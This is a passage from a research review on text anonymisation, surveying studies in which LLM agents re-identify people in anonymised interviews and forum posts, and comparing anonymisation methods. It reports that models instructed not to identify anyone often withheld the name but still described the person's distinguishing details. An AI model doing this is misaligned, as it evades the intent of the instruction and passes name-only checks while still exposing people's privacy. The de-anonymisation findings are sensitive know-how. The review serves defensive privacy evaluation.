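Longformer protected 99.7% of the direct identifiers by the all-mentions rule, but only 33% of personal details by this measure. The contrast somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the measure gives sex and nationality as much weight as a name, and someone who infers that an applicant is a Polish man hasn't identified him. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can mislead. They also found that a method designed to protect one person can leave the others in the text less protected. In one version, it protected 47% of the applicant's details but 36% across everyone mentioned, which would matter if the patient's story also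 described relatives.

A stricter test is whether an AI can name the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their real names. After the direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Lermen and colleagues caution that these people were much easier to identify than most anonymous users. They also tested interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying information partly removed, and judged that the agent had identified 9 of 33 scientists who discussed their past research.

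That rate doesn't apply to the whole collection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%), but had no list of participants to check them against. To test against known answers, they generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The five best AI set-ups identified 47–48% of these people. Three models identified 15–28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

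Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 of these interviews, chosen from those that at least one of 12 set-ups had solved:

| Treatment | Characters changed | People identified, average of 12 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| A trained model masks identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

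After Presidio's masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The researchers had already removed all personal names, so Presidio had little left to find, and the result doesn't show that masking names is useless. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years. An analysis of the successful identifications marked about 4% of the characters as identifying, so a small share of the text carried the harm here too.

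False details may lead a reader to the wrong person, a drawback the table doesn't show. When a set-up's search results included the right person but it chose someone else, it usually named a specific stranger. An outcome test should count those errors too.

Wen and Li also tried instructing the models not to identify anyone. In 989 runs the model withheld the name, but in 58% of those it still described the person's distinguishing details. A grader that checked only for a name would pass these answers, even though some contained enough detail to find the person.

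### What else the risk depends on

The outcome also depends on who can read the text and what they already know. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) tests the benchmark's court cases against two kinds of reader, one with general information from the web and one, as a worst case, with the original judgments. *What is the patient re-identification risk*, which concerns medical text that only approved researchers can read, writes the risk as

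chance of a leak × chance that a reader recognises it × chance that such a reader gets access.

The second factor can be small if the hospital replaces the names it finds with realistic false ones, because readers then can't tell which name is the real one the hospital missed. The paper bases the first factor on the recall of the best systems, about 97–99%. But 98% recall per mention can mean a 64% chance of a leak per document, as in the 50-mention example. False names also don't disguise an unusual job in a small town.

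European and Canadian regulators already recommend a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, roughly the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. The risk estimate combines the proportion of identifiers that the system detects with the number of people who share the same indirect identifiers. Many technical studies measure only detection. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, for example, measures how well systems mask tokens and acknowledges that it didn't evaluate the remaining risk of identification.

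### What protection costs

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that removing all private information from a text might mean removing almost all of the text. Benchmarks therefore measure how much useful content remains as well as how much private information leaks. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) reports both scores, and gives unaltered court cases 0 for privacy and 100 for usefulness. A blank page would presumably get the reverse. Averaging the two scores would hide both failures, just as averaging helpfulness and safety scores would in training.

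Pilán and colleagues weight each unnecessarily masked token by how much information it carried:

information = −log p,

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the hidden token from its context. Masking a predictable "the" costs almost nothing, while masking a rare diagnosis costs a lot.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured privacy and usefulness on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that AI agents had already matched to people. Three models tried to identify the participants again after each anonymisation treatment. Usefulness was the proportion of 4,758 combinations of facts that a reader could still recover, where each combination linked a participant's background to something they said.

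| Method | People identified, of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Single rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier LLM anonymiser, which rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes, mildest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
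| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA first looks for details that could identify the particular person, then masks them and writes vaguer replacements. It beat the earlier anonymiser on both measures, so better protection doesn't always mean losing more information. Much of the gain in privacy came from tailoring the search to each interview. A version built on the same model, GPT-4.1, but limited to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation, left 8–14 people identifiable, compared with 0–6 for the tailored version. The sample is small, so even 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

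When AURA chooses between candidate rewrites, it compares privacy first and uses usefulness only to break ties, so usefulness can't make up for a worse leak. But it adds up the severity of each text's leaks, so a text with one serious leak can still be chosen over a text with several mild ones.

Other work also shows that the trade-off remains. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested five levels of strictness and found that correct inferences and usefulness fell together on every model. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) seems to avoid the trade-off, with 99% recall and up to 96% on a question-answering measure of usefulness. However, recall is the share of identifiers a system finds, and the court cases show how much a reader can infer even after nearly all identifiers are removed.

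### What carries over to other hazards

Someone testing a filter for dangerous technical content could use the main scoring rule and count an answer as failed if one critical item remains, much like the override for critical items in a rubric. The all-mentions rule also applies, because deleting a quantity from step Y doesn't remove it from the answer if a summary at the end repeats it. Critical items also need their own score, since a combined score will mostly reflect the many minor items, as it did with Presidio.

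Lists carry over less well to chemical procedures, because no record contains every quantity, substitution or shortcut that could make one work. A hospital knows its patients' names and can search for them, and a lawyer for Epstein's victims told Good Morning America that the Justice Department could simply have typed in the names and redacted them. Even in the Epstein case the list was incomplete, since victims and their lawyers later supplied nicknames, email addresses and relatives' names.

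Outcome tests are also harder to copy, because nobody can safely check step Y the way Wen and Li could check each guess against a known identity. Experts would instead have to judge whether a particular reader could complete the procedure from the remaining text.
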